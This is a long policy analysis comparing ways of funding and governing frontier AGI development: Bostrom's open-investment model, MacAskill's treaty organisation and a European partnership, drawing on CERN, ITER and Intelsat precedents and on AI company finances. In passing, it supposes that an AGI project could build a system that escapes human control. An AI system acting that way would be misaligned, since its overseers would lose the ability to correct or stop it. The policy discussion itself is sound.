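The American payment would be a little under 2% of annual US GDP. The free shares alone would cost the United States $58 billion. Congress could afford the payment, but would probably ask why taxpayers should pay for something that private investors already fund.

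The other eight founders would pay $21 billion each on average. For New Zealand, that would be about 8% of a year's national output, so the eight would presumably split their share in proportion to the size of their economies. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom would then pay most of that share.

An allied government would pay a similar price for a stake in MacAskill's organisation as for the same stake in Anthropic. The average founding government would get just under 2% of the organisation's equity, and the same percentage of Anthropic would have cost roughly $20 billion at the November offer price. A founding government would also get a real say in major decisions, which Anthropic's shareholders do not have. But it would have to stop its own frontier training and couldn't easily sell its stake if the project went badly.

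The calculation also assumes that other countries, companies and individuals buy the remaining 23%. If nobody did, the founders would have to cover the full $1 trillion, with the United States paying $776 billion and the others $224 billion. Companies would be the most likely buyers, but they would get no votes and might be paying for a project that replaced their own. MacAskill proposes selling these shares in stages to fund successive training runs, so a disappointing early model could deter buyers and leave the founders to pay more for the next one.

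The project would be much easier to fund if it started soon. MacAskill's most ambitious suggestion is a training run ten times the size of the leading one. On the projection for 2027, this would cost $28 billion, of which the United States would pay about $16 billion and the eight other founders less than $5 billion together. On his forecast, a run ten times the size of the leading one at that time would cost $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and he concedes that even $1 trillion might be "politically quite difficult". Governments are most likely to agree on such a project when AGI looks close, which is also when it would cost the most.

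MacAskill suggests that governments could also help by promising to buy large numbers of chips in the future, so that manufacturers can expand with less risk, and by commissioning power plants or relaxing planning rules for data centres. These measures might speed up a project as much as extra money would. But they would work just as well for private companies, so they are a weak argument for an international organisation.

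### Whether open investment removes the need for public money

Bostrom writes that OGI "obviates the need for massive government funding" compared with a national project. Compared with an Intelsat-type body, he makes the weaker claim that OGI "alleviates the need for state funding", because private investors and state funds could provide some or all of the money.

Events have supported the stronger version for OGI-N. Bostrom noted in 2025 that private companies had raised enough without listing, but that few private investors would be rich enough once a company needed hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic then sold shares to the public and raised more in one month than in any of its private rounds. Bostrom estimates that the paperwork for a listed company of this size costs perhaps $100 million a year, which is a small fraction of what it can raise.

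A company that had to build a clear lead would need far more. Raising $1 trillion would take more than eight share sales the size of Anthropic's in November, and each would reduce the existing owners' stake. But the companies' plans are already approaching this scale. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI raised its computing target from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Much of this money will pay for running models for customers, so these plans don't mean that either company could afford a trillion-dollar training run.

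OGI-1 would be more expensive for the public. Bostrom suggests that governments could help the favoured company with subsidies and tax breaks, and a tax break costs the treasury money just as a grant does. He also expects the company to raise money cheaply because of its official status, partly because investors would assume that the government wouldn't let it fail. The US government had a similar relationship with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned mortgage companies. It took control of them in 2008 and put in about $190 billion, though it later got back more than that. OGI-1 could therefore spare taxpayers the initial bill but still leave them with much of the risk.

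The weaker version of Bostrom's claim is sound for both forms of OGI. Private investors are already paying for a large part of AGI development, but they pay for what they expect to be profitable. If governments wanted a company to pause for a year, to spend heavily on safety research that its competitors could copy, or to provide AI cheaply to poor countries, they might have to pay for it themselves.

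### What investors want in return

Anthropic is valued at more than $1 trillion, so its value would have to rise by over $100 billion a year for its investors to earn 10% annually. This gives the directors a strong reason to release new models quickly. The company's duty to its public purpose and the founders' majority of the votes let the directors resist that pressure for a while, but they may still have to ask investors for more money later.

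For now, the listing has made Anthropic less dependent on investors. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The November proceeds bring this to about $264 billion, enough to cover costs at the third-quarter rate for almost four years without any revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a dangerous model for several months. However, its costs are rising quickly, and it has committed to paying for computing power that is worth buying only if sales keep growing.

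A treaty organisation might be no more patient than private investors. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would expect profits in proportion to their investment, and a finance minister who had spent $20 billion would want results before the next election. A research laboratory like CERN faces less of this pressure because nobody invests in it for profit.

### When investors lose confidence

Private funding depends on investors continuing to expect profits. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Investors still bought its shares, but the next sale might be difficult if growth slowed much further.

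OpenAI is more exposed because its costs are much higher than its revenue. It had over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, and expected to use up $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On those forecasts, it would run out of money near the end of 2027 unless it raised more. In July it told investors that it expected to use up $278 billion in total, which was less than it had previously forecast but nearly four times what it had in March.

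Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, bought shares in its private sale in November, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. Such investments make sense for suppliers that want a large customer to survive. But if demand for AI fell, the suppliers would lose sales and their shares in Anthropic would lose value, just when the company most needed their help.

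A loss of confidence needn't stop the work. Intelsat, by then a private company, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020 with nearly $15 billion of debt, and its satellites kept operating while it reorganised. An AI company in the same position could probably keep serving customers with its existing models, but it would have more trouble paying for the next training run, and a competitor or a foreign fund might buy it cheaply. Under OGI-N, other companies could continue at the frontier, whereas OGI-1 would depend on one company's finances, so the government would be under great pressure to rescue that company.

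### When governments stop paying

The main advantage of public money is that it doesn't depend on profits. CERN's members have paid for particle physics for over seventy years, and ITER's members have kept building a reactor that isn't yet operating. Governments can also usually borrow more cheaply than companies.

Most parliaments vote on spending every year, and a new majority can refuse to pay for its predecessor's project. In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty came into force, the US Congress provided $10.7 million of the $160 million the president had requested for the project. Other countries could carry on because the American share of ITER was small, but an AGI organisation that relied on the United States for 58% of its money could not carry on if Congress did the same.

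Governments also withhold money for reasons unrelated to a project's performance. The United States, which had been providing 22% of UNESCO's budget, stopped paying its dues in 2011 after the other members admitted Palestine, because an American law forbade funding any UN agency that did so. An AGI organisation would deal with far more sensitive questions than UNESCO, and its largest member could delay payment to get its way after losing a vote.

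The treaty could reduce these risks by requiring members to pay several years in advance, or to forfeit equity and votes if they fell behind. Even the United States could lose its majority under the second rule, since its share is only 52%. The organisation could also borrow from private investors against its members' guarantees, as the World Bank does, so that one late payment didn't stop a training run. Congress would have to approve such a guarantee in advance, and might be as reluctant to guarantee several hundred billion dollars as to spend it.

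Private funding is more reliable than public funding while AI is profitable, but less reliable if profits disappoint and governments still care about the project. AI companies' revenue is growing fast, so OGI currently has the advantage. The most worrying scenario for OGI is a long safety pause, when developers would have high costs and no new products to sell. A treaty organisation might be better at funding such a pause, provided its members agreed it was necessary.

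### Whether mid-sized powers can compete by pooling

Popa-Fabre and colleagues argue for a partnership on the grounds that training a model costs the same however many countries use it. The cost of using the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. If seven countries split the cost of the $6.6 billion training run projected for 2028, each would pay less than $1 billion and get the same model.

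The logic is correct, and a run of that size would be well within their means, but training is only part of the cost. Popa-Fabre and colleagues accept that infrastructure would cost tens of billions and that the partnership would need constant research between runs. They don't expect the partnership to match American spending, at least in the short term, and count on cheaper methods like those of DeepSeek and Mistral to keep it near the frontier.

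European governments committed more money in 2026. In July the European Commission offered €10 billion for seven AI "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). In September 19 EU countries launched a separate project to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). These sums make the pooling argument more credible than it was in 2025. The €30 billion for gigafactories, about $34 billion, would exceed the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2028.

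However, the money will pay for seven sites, and the companies that build them will have other customers. Popa-Fabre and colleagues acknowledge that one large concentration of chips has some advantage over several smaller ones. They also expected five gigafactories to deliver their chips by 2027, but in July 2026 the Commission was only beginning to invite bids. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $34 billion in about six months.

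Newcomers may also pay more for the same computing power. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than computing under its long-term contracts. Popa-Fabre and colleagues suggest that the partnership could begin by renting computing power, in which case it would face the same high prices. If it built its own data centres in the EU, it would pay two or three times as much for electricity as its American and Chinese competitors, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites.

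The evidence for cheaper methods has also weakened. McNeil writes that Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. DeepSeek has done better, but if American agencies are right that it distilled American models, some of its savings came from other companies' expensive research. A partnership that wanted to be independent of the United States could not count on doing the same.

Even if the partnership found a way to train equally good models for a tenth of the cost, it might not close the gap, because American companies could use the same method with ten times the money. The partnership would keep its advantage only while the method stayed secret, and the European Future AI Initiative has promised to practise open science. The partnership can probably afford a good model that its members control, which may be worth the price. It is much less likely to reach AGI first unless its governments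 spend many times what they have promised.

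## Organisational efficiency

Efficiency here means the results an organisation gets for its resources and time. A European laboratory with a tenth of an American company's budget could keep up if it got ten times as much out of every euro. This definition leaves out the years spent founding the organisation and whether the results are good for the world, so a company that built a dangerous AGI quickly and cheaply would score well.

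An organisation's efficiency depends mainly on how it makes decisions, hires and pays people, and buys what it needs, and on how much of its work others are already doing.

### Decisions and staff

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill counts bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project. He fears it could make the project fall behind its competitors, or make it so incompetent that people lose control of the AI.

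Vetoes are one source of delay. Suppose nine governments each approve 95% of a director's requests, and their objections are unrelated. If each government has a veto, about 63% of the requests (0.95⁹) will pass the first time. The director of a particle accelerator can probably tolerate this, but an AI developer may want to change its plans every week. MacAskill's plan avoids most vetoes by letting the United States decide ordinary matters alone, which is faster but gives the allies less say.

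Popa-Fabre and colleagues would give their partnership's leaders broad freedom to make decisions. They acknowledge that long searches for consensus have held back some earlier international projects, and they warn against short-term funding and against giving the work to a general-purpose agency with little expertise in frontier AI.

Hiring can be slow for political reasons. The United Nations sets target ranges for how many staff in certain posts should come from each country, so a manager may have to pass over the best candidate. International organisations also usually have fixed salary scales. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and governments would find it hard to defend such pay in parliament.

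Public AI bodies already have some trouble with staffing. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that EuroHPC, the EU body behind Europe's public supercomputers, had missed its recruitment targets for the previous year. A new AI programme had also slowed its spending under an existing one. But CERN has attracted excellent physicists for decades without paying bankers' salaries, because it has machines they can't use anywhere else. An AGI laboratory could do the same only if its computers were at least as good as the companies'. MacAskill's plan mostly avoids the problem, since the contractors would set their own engineers' pay.

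### How a fair-return rule raises costs

The European Space Agency has long used a fair-return rule, which gives each member country contracts in proportion to what it pays in. Such a rule helps governments justify their contributions at home, but it can send work to a firm that is not the best suited to it.

Suppose an AGI laboratory needs a cooling system. A French firm bids $100 million and a German firm bids $130 million for equipment of the same quality. Germany pays 20% of the laboratory's budget, but German firms have won only 10% of its contracts, so a rule that matches contracts to contributions favours the German bid. Choosing that bid costs the members an extra $30 million. Germany pays only $6 million of this, and its firm gets $130 million in sales. The German government therefore has a good reason to defend the rule, even though it raises the laboratory's costs.

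If the laboratory made a quarter of its purchases from firms that charged 30% more, its total bill would rise by 7.5%. A delay could cost more. If one of those firms took six months longer to deliver, and a $20 billion computing cluster with a four-year working life stood idle in the meantime, the laboratory would lose $2.5 billion worth of computing.

CERN has a gentler version of the rule. If the lowest bidder comes from a country that has already had its share of contracts, CERN may give the contract to a firm from a country that hasn't, provided that firm's bid was no more than 20% higher and it agrees to match the lowest price. The German firm in the example would not qualify. If it had bid $118 million, it could have won the contract by lowering its price to $100 million, at no extra cost to the other members.

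Intelsat had a stricter rule. Forethought reports that members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms were competitive on price and quality. Comsat, which managed Intelsat, chose outside companies by competition to develop the satellites. This helped Intelsat cover every continent within five years of its founding. But American firms won most of the early work, which European governments resented. An efficient purchasing rule can therefore reduce members' support for an organisation.

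A strict fair-return rule would work especially badly for AGI. The United States might pay about 58% of the cost of MacAskill's project. If 60% of the budget went to chips from American companies, those purchases alone would exceed the country's share of the contracts, and the rule would leave nothing for American AI companies, which are the best qualified to do the work.

Spreading data centres among the members has a similar effect to a fair-return rule, because each country gets some of the construction work. MacAskill would put half of the data centres outside the United States, although he notes that the United States generally has cheaper electricity than the other likely founding countries and could expand its supply more easily.

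### Two particle colliders

Big public projects often run late and over budget, no matter who manages them. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the United States and CERN each set out to build the world's most powerful particle collider. The American one was the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, and CERN's was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva.

| | Superconducting Super Collider | Large Hadron Collider |
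|---|---|---|
| Organisation | US government | CERN |
| Tunnel | New, 87 km | Existing, 27 km |
| Planned collision energy | 40 trillion electronvolts | 14 trillion electronvolts |
| Early cost estimate | $4.4 billion (1987) | 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator (mid-1990s) |
| Later cost | About $11 billion (1993 estimate) | About 3.7 billion Swiss francs |
| Planned completion | Late 1990s | 2005 |
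| Outcome | Congress cancelled it in 1993 | First beam in 2008, regular high-energy collisions from 2010 |

The international project clearly did better than the American collider, on which the United States spent about $2 billion without finishing the tunnel. CERN's costs rose by roughly 40%, although the later figure also covers some research and work on older machines. A 2001 review found that the accelerator was about 480 million francs, or 18%, over budget, and CERN borrowed money and delayed the opening to deal with the overrun. The collider was three years late, and an electrical fault stopped it for another year soon after it started. But in 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle they had been looking for since the 1960s.

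The comparison is not entirely fair to the Americans, because their machine was much more ambitious. They also had to dig a new tunnel and build a new organisation in Texas, while CERN already had a tunnel, smaller accelerators to feed the new one, and staff who had worked together for years. The United States hoped for well over $1 billion from other countries, but it had designed the machine largely without them and received very little.

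This suggests that experience and existing equipment matter more than the number of governments involved. For AGI, this counts in favour of the existing companies, whether they work for shareholders or under contract to a treaty organisation. A new laboratory's position would be more like that of the Texas project, even if it were called a CERN for AI.

### ITER's parts, costs and delays

ITER, whose members supply most of the reactor as finished parts, has had much more trouble than CERN. *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the US Congress's auditors (GAO), explains that each member has to deliver its assigned parts and manage their cost and schedule, while the central organisation sets the designs and assembles the reactor.

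This arrangement is an extreme form of a fair-return rule. The director can't simply move work from a slow supplier to a faster one, because the work belongs to a member. A member may also block a sensible design change. If the change would save the other members $300 million but cost that member $100 million, it has no reason to agree unless the others compensate it.

American law makes such bargains harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), Congress required the United States to make a share of the high-technology parts at least as large as its share of the funding, and barred it from paying for cost overruns on parts made in other member countries. These rules reasonably protect American taxpayers, but if every member insisted on them, nobody could move work to the cheapest supplier or share the cost of fixing a problem.

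The reactor's schedule has changed repeatedly. The table gives the dates for its first operation and for its first use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel it needs for its main experiments.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| In force in April 2014 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The planned start of the main experiments slipped by 12 years in the ten years between the first of these plans and the last. The nine-year delay to first operation between the 2016 and 2024 plans is less serious than it looks. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* explains that the 2025 date was for a brief, largely symbolic test, while the reactor should start in 2034 with many more of its systems in place.

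Nobody has a reliable figure for ITER's total cost, which makes the project hard to run efficiently. Physics World gives estimates of €5 billion in 2001 and around €15 billion in 2010, with another €5 billion for the delay announced in 2024. The Congressional Research Service starts from $10 billion, adjusted for inflation, and adds $10.4 billion for later increases. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, did not want to give a total in 2024 because so many contributions are made in parts rather than money.

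Individual members' estimates are clearer. GAO found that the expected cost of the American contribution had risen from $1.122 billion to $3.915 billion, while its completion date had slipped by 20 years. The US Energy Department couldn't set a final budget, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. The European Court of Auditors reported that the estimate for Europe's much larger contribution rose from €21.2 billion to €25.8 billion in 2024, mostly because of the new plan.

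The new plan runs until 2059, but the members' treaty ends in 2042 and their council can extend it by only ten years. When the auditors reported in 2025, the council had still not formally approved the plan and was using it only as a working document.

Some of the trouble had little to do with governance. The pandemic disrupted suppliers, engineers found cracks in cooling pipes, and the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly. Replacing beryllium with tungsten in the reactor's inner wall will alone cost about $1 billion. Nobody has built a reactor like this before. National fusion projects have overrun too. The laser-based US National Ignition Facility opened years late at several times its original estimated cost. In 2022 it became the first fusion device to release more energy than went directly into the fuel.

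ITER has also improved. After an independent assessment in 2013 called for changes in management and governance, its council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to Fusion Power Associates. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of schedule. This is good evidence that the organisation can now meet its targets, though its managers had recently made the schedule much easier.

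An AGI laboratory could repeat ITER's mistake if its members contributed computing time on their own machines, as EFAI's members plan to. Computing time is easier to combine than reactor parts, and Popa-Fabre and colleagues cite a French-British project that used separate national computers for the same training work. But a laboratory using several national supercomputers would have to fit its experiments around their different equipment and timetables. If the members paid in cash, the director could buy one large cluster.

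### Why some international organisations perform better

CERN and ITER are both international, so the number of governments involved can't explain the difference between them. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist at Oxford who helped write the blueprint for mid-sized powers, looked for a more general explanation in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). He compared the performance of about 50 international organisations and studied three food and agriculture organisations in more detail.

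Lall found that international organisations suffer more from governments using them to promote narrow national interests than from officials pursuing their own interests, a common explanation for poor performance. Organisations performed better when their officials could make policy without government interference. Officials were more likely to have this independence in practice if they had formed alliances with groups such as charities and businesses, or if their work was hard for governments to monitor. A promise of independence in the founding treaty was not enough to secure it.

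Julia Gray reached a compatible result in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), a study of regional economic organisations. Only about half were functioning properly, while nearly 40% were "zombies" that still existed but made little progress towards their goals. The healthier organisations tended to be more independent and better at attracting skilled staff.

These studies cover organisations that mostly give aid, set rules or promote trade, so they are only a rough guide to how an AGI laboratory would perform. Governments find frontier AI research very hard to monitor, which on Lall's theory should give the staff of an international project more independence and make it more efficient. But that independence would defeat much of the project's purpose, which is to let several governments control what the developers do.

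An international organisation would probably be most efficient if it left nearly all decisions to its managers and bought from the best supplier. But jobs, contracts and influence are among the main reasons governments join. Intelsat managed this tension fairly well for some years, partly because one member had most of the technology and most of the votes.

### Private companies by the same standard

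AI companies can make decisions quickly. In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in about four months. In July 2026 the European Commission was still inviting bids for data centres of a similar size. Companies can also pay whatever they think a researcher is worth and buy from any supplier the law allows.

High pay helps a single company more than it helps AI development as a whole. If five companies bid for the same thousand researchers, salaries will rise long before universities can train more people, and a company that gains better staff takes them from the others. However, researchers who change companies take ideas with them, which reduces duplicated work.

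Companies waste money too. Meta, for example, has struggled to reach the frontier despite its huge supply of chips. Competition also pushes companies to release models early, which takes engineers away from longer-term research and can lead to expensive repairs later. Popa-Fabre and colleagues argue that a public partnership could use its resources more strategically because it wouldn't have to chase quarterly profits or market share. This is plausible, but governments might be no more patient than investors.

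Under MacAskill's plan, the organisation's efficiency would depend heavily on how it paid its contractors. Contractors who were paid their costs plus a fee would have little reason to save money, while those paid a fixed price would want a large margin because nobody could predict what the research would cost. The organisation could reduce both problems by making companies compete for each new training run, as Intelsat did for its satellites. But the company that had trained the last model would know far more about it than any rival bidder.

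### What pooling would save and competition adds

Private AI development wastes money most clearly when several companies pay to train similar models. Popa-Fabre and colleagues project that a training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027. If five companies each paid for one, they would spend $14 billion. A joint project could train a single model and save $11.2 billion, or spend the full $14 billion on one run five times as large.

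The saving is small compared with the industry's total costs. Anthropic alone now spends more than that in a quarter, and much of the money goes on serving customers, who would need about as much computing power whoever owned the model. A joint project may save more on research. Companies rarely publish their failures, so all five may pay to discover that the same promising idea doesn't work, while a joint project would have to discover it only once.

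Some repetition is useful, however. Suppose each of five companies has a 30% chance of finding an important new method in a given year, and they all try different approaches. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, compared with 30% for a single project that tried only one approach. In practice the benefit is smaller because the leading companies watch each other closely and use similar methods.

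A joint project can also have some internal competition. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work. At the Large Hadron Collider, two teams built separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and each found the Higgs boson independently. CERN's members paid for two detectors so each team could check the other's results.

Teams inside one organisation depend on the same managers for money. If those managers reject an unusual idea, its supporters can't take it to another investor. MacAskill lists reduced innovation among the disadvantages of centralising AGI development. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a monopoly was wasting money because they would have nothing to compare it with. When companies compete, customers can compare their models and prices.

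The efficiency argument for pooling supports having fewer projects, whoever owns them. OGI-1 would avoid duplicate training runs just as effectively as a treaty organisation, and would lose the benefits of competition in the same way. OGI-N would keep both the duplication and those benefits. The mid-sized powers' partnership, or any other international laboratory that joined the existing companies in the race, would save its members from each building their own model but would add another training run to the world's total.

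### Whether the lack of a public AGI project proves anything

Bostrom observed in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AI project and that, as far as the public knew, no national government was either. He also wrote that many international bodies are slow and may be unable to run a competitive project.

His observation still seems to be true in December 2026. EFAI is the closest to an exception, but it hasn't started work yet. The new cooperation organisation in Shanghai isn't meant to build AGI. A government could be running a secret project, though it would have trouble hiding the chips and electricity it needed.

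Governments and international teams have tried to build smaller models:

- In 2022 a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries released BLOOM, which they had trained on a French public supercomputer. It was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3 but came out two years later and generally performed less well.
- In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon. For a time it led a popular ranking of open models, though it was well behind GPT-4.
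- In 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a model they designed mainly to be open and to comply with the law.

Public institutions can evidently train competent models. None of these projects had a budget close to that of a leading American company, so their results don't show what a well-funded public project could do. BLOOM came closest to being an international project, but most of its researchers were volunteers and no treaty organisation ran it.

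The absence of a public frontier project is therefore weak evidence that governments couldn't run one well. It is stronger evidence that they are slow to start one or unwilling to pay for it. Those are real disadvantages, but they belong under political feasibility, time and funding, and including them under efficiency as well would count them twice.

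## What the five measures leave out

The five measures concern whether an organisation can be set up and do its work well, not whether the results are good for the world. An AGI project could win governments' support, start quickly, keep its secrets, raise plenty of money and spend it efficiently, and still build a system that escapes human control or makes its owners too powerful for anyone to challenge.

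Bostrom didn't intend the five measures as a complete test. Early in his paper he lists other goals, including AI safety, democratic oversight, legitimacy and fair sharing of benefits, and accepts that no structure can fully achieve them all. The five measures focus on areas where new international organisations tend to be weak.

### MacAskill's criteria

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill gives five criteria of his own, roughly in order of importance:

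1. The project is politically feasible.
2. It has at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, which gives it room to slow down.
3. No single country ends up controlling superintelligence.
4. Countries outside the project benefit from it, so they have less reason to steal its models, race against it or threaten it.
5. Where possible, it avoids making major decisions permanent.

Only political feasibility is also one of Bostrom's measures, although MacAskill mentions security as an advantage of a monopoly. He thinks most of the gains would come from having a monopoly and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

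These criteria favour his plan much as the five measures favour OGI. A monopoly is valuable mainly because it lets the developer slow down, so making it a criterion in its own right rules out OGI-N before the comparison begins. A fairer criterion would be how well each model allows a pause.

### Room to slow down

A leading developer that wants to stay ahead can pause only until the next developer catches up. Suppose the best American company is three months ahead of its closest American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. Under OGI-N, it could pause for three months. A single organisation that had absorbed all the American companies could pause for nine months. MacAskill adds that a monopoly could ban particularly dangerous uses of AI and prioritise uses with less commercial or military value, which competing companies might neglect.

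OGI-1 would have the same nine-month lead, so this is an argument for having one project, whoever owns it. Neither version of the monopoly would allow a longer pause unless China also slowed down. Bostrom points out that none of the models he compares would stop rivals without further agreements. Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a competing system, Intersputnik. MacAskill's ban on outside training would be part of such an agreement, but China could still stay out and carry on.

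The people in charge would also have to use their lead to pause training. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the decision to continue training isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could make it alone. The allies' best chance to insist on pauses would come earlier, when members agreed by a two-thirds vote on a responsible scaling policy. Such a policy ties the development of more capable models to safety measures. If it specified which test results required a pause, the United States would have to break the rules to continue after those results.

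### Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might become able to design their own successors before most institutions are prepared. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

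Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in front.

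There are reasons to be cautious about this statement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the statement came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". A conditional promise also requires no action until others meet the conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agreed with the warning but said the company had understated how hard the technology would be to control.

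The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since repeated the main condition. On 6 December he wrote that the United States should not pause unless China does too. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but added "we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He also wants the freeze to be verifiable, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. In September he had called the pace of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*).

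If Anthropic's view is typical of the leading companies, a long pause depends less on who owns the developers than on whether the United States and China can check each other's work. Governments could negotiate such checks under either model. Under MacAskill's plan, members would already accept inspection of large training runs, and a single Western project would leave fewer laboratories to inspect. OGI-N would leave several laboratories, but each would have a reason to report a competitor that cheated.

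### Concentrated power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme case in which AI improves very quickly after the first AGI, which might put the project that built it so far ahead that it effectively governs the world. Forethought thinks a company is less likely to reach this position than a government project, because the company's home government starts with far more power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force.

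But if a company did reach it, the result could be worse. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power. A chief executive whose AGI obeyed him might outwit the board or ignore the shareholders. Even if the board and shareholders kept control, the largest shareholders represent a small part of society.

Forethought expects that a government would step in before this happened, probably in haste and without other countries. OGI would then become a national project, which neither Bostrom nor MacAskill wants. To avoid this, OGI needs a government that can control the company but won't seize it. Bostrom's protections are meant to prevent seizure, but the better they worked, the harder it would be for the government to stop a company that had become too powerful.

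Bostrom describes the arrangement as a kind of "dual veto". The company can refuse to build or release a system, and the government can forbid it, whereas a national project needs only the government's approval. The dual veto protects against the company or the government acting alone, but it fails if the president and the chief executive want the same thing. It also gives other countries little reassurance, since both would be American.

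MacAskill's plan adds a check from other countries. He argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and each member would fear domination by the others. If each of the nine founding members' leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than 0.1%.

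This is too optimistic for his own plan. Political movements spread across borders, so the chances aren't independent. The United States, one of nine founders, would also have a majority of the votes. The allies' protection would depend mostly on the founders' consent rule, which the draft treaty omits. The draft does say the AI's instructions should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. That could be a very valuable safeguard if inspectors could reliably check the AI's loyalties.

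Forethought has not always favoured a joint project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* offered a very uncertain best guess that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation but concedes that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards. These worries about centralisation apply to OGI-1 as well as to a treaty organisation. Only OGI-N keeps power divided among several developers, which means giving up most of the ability to pause.

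### Legitimacy

Legitimacy matters in practice because countries that think an arrangement has no right to govern AGI will be more willing to evade its rules. Bostrom accepts that an official partnership between governments might seem a more dignified way to lead humanity into a new era than a foreign company. Forethought argues that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power.

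MacAskill's nine founders, however, would have only a limited claim to speak for the world, since they have about 9% of its population but would start with 67% of the equity. Forethought defends a coalition of democracies partly by counting how many people the controllers represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about tenfold. This is a reasonable way to measure the range of moral views in the project, but someone in India or Nigeria could fairly object that only the second step would include them.

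Neither model gives the public a vote on whether to build AGI. One critic of OGI objected that most people have never agreed to any risk of extinction. Bostrom replied that people would probably live longer on average with AGI, even if the chance of aligning it (making it reliably pursue what people want) were quite small. For example, if someone would otherwise live another 40 years, a 10% chance of living 1,000 years gives them 100 years on average. The critic answered that this average leaves out what it would mean for humanity to end, and that nobody should take this gamble for other people. The same objection applies to MacAskill's organisation, which would eventually build superintelligence.

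### Who would own the benefits

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare OGI with a US national project. This measure of inequality is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. World wealth had a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 in 2022. Share ownership is more unequal than wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth. Bostrom therefore estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and uses this figure for OGI.

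To calculate a Gini coefficient, one lines up the world's people from the smallest owner to the largest and plots the share of the total they own as each person is added. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the curve. In a US national project, the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere would own nothing, and Bostrom generously assumes that Americans would all own equal amounts. The area is then a triangle of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so the coefficient is about 0.96. Even with that assumption, OGI is slightly less unequal by this measure.

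He gives no figure for an international organisation, but the equity shares in MacAskill's plan can be used to estimate one roughly. The calculation below assumes that everyone within a country owns the same amount and that the 33% not held by the founders is spread evenly over the rest of the world. The eight other founding countries have about 420 million people, 5.1% of the world's population.

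| | Population | Equity | Running total of equity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 90.7% | 33% | 33% | 0.907 × (0 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 0.1497 |
| Eight other founders | 5.1% | 15% | 48% | 0.051 × (0.33 + 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.0207 |
| United States | 4.2% | 52% | 100% | 0.042 × (0.48 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.0311 |

The areas add up to about 0.20, which gives a coefficient of about 0.60.

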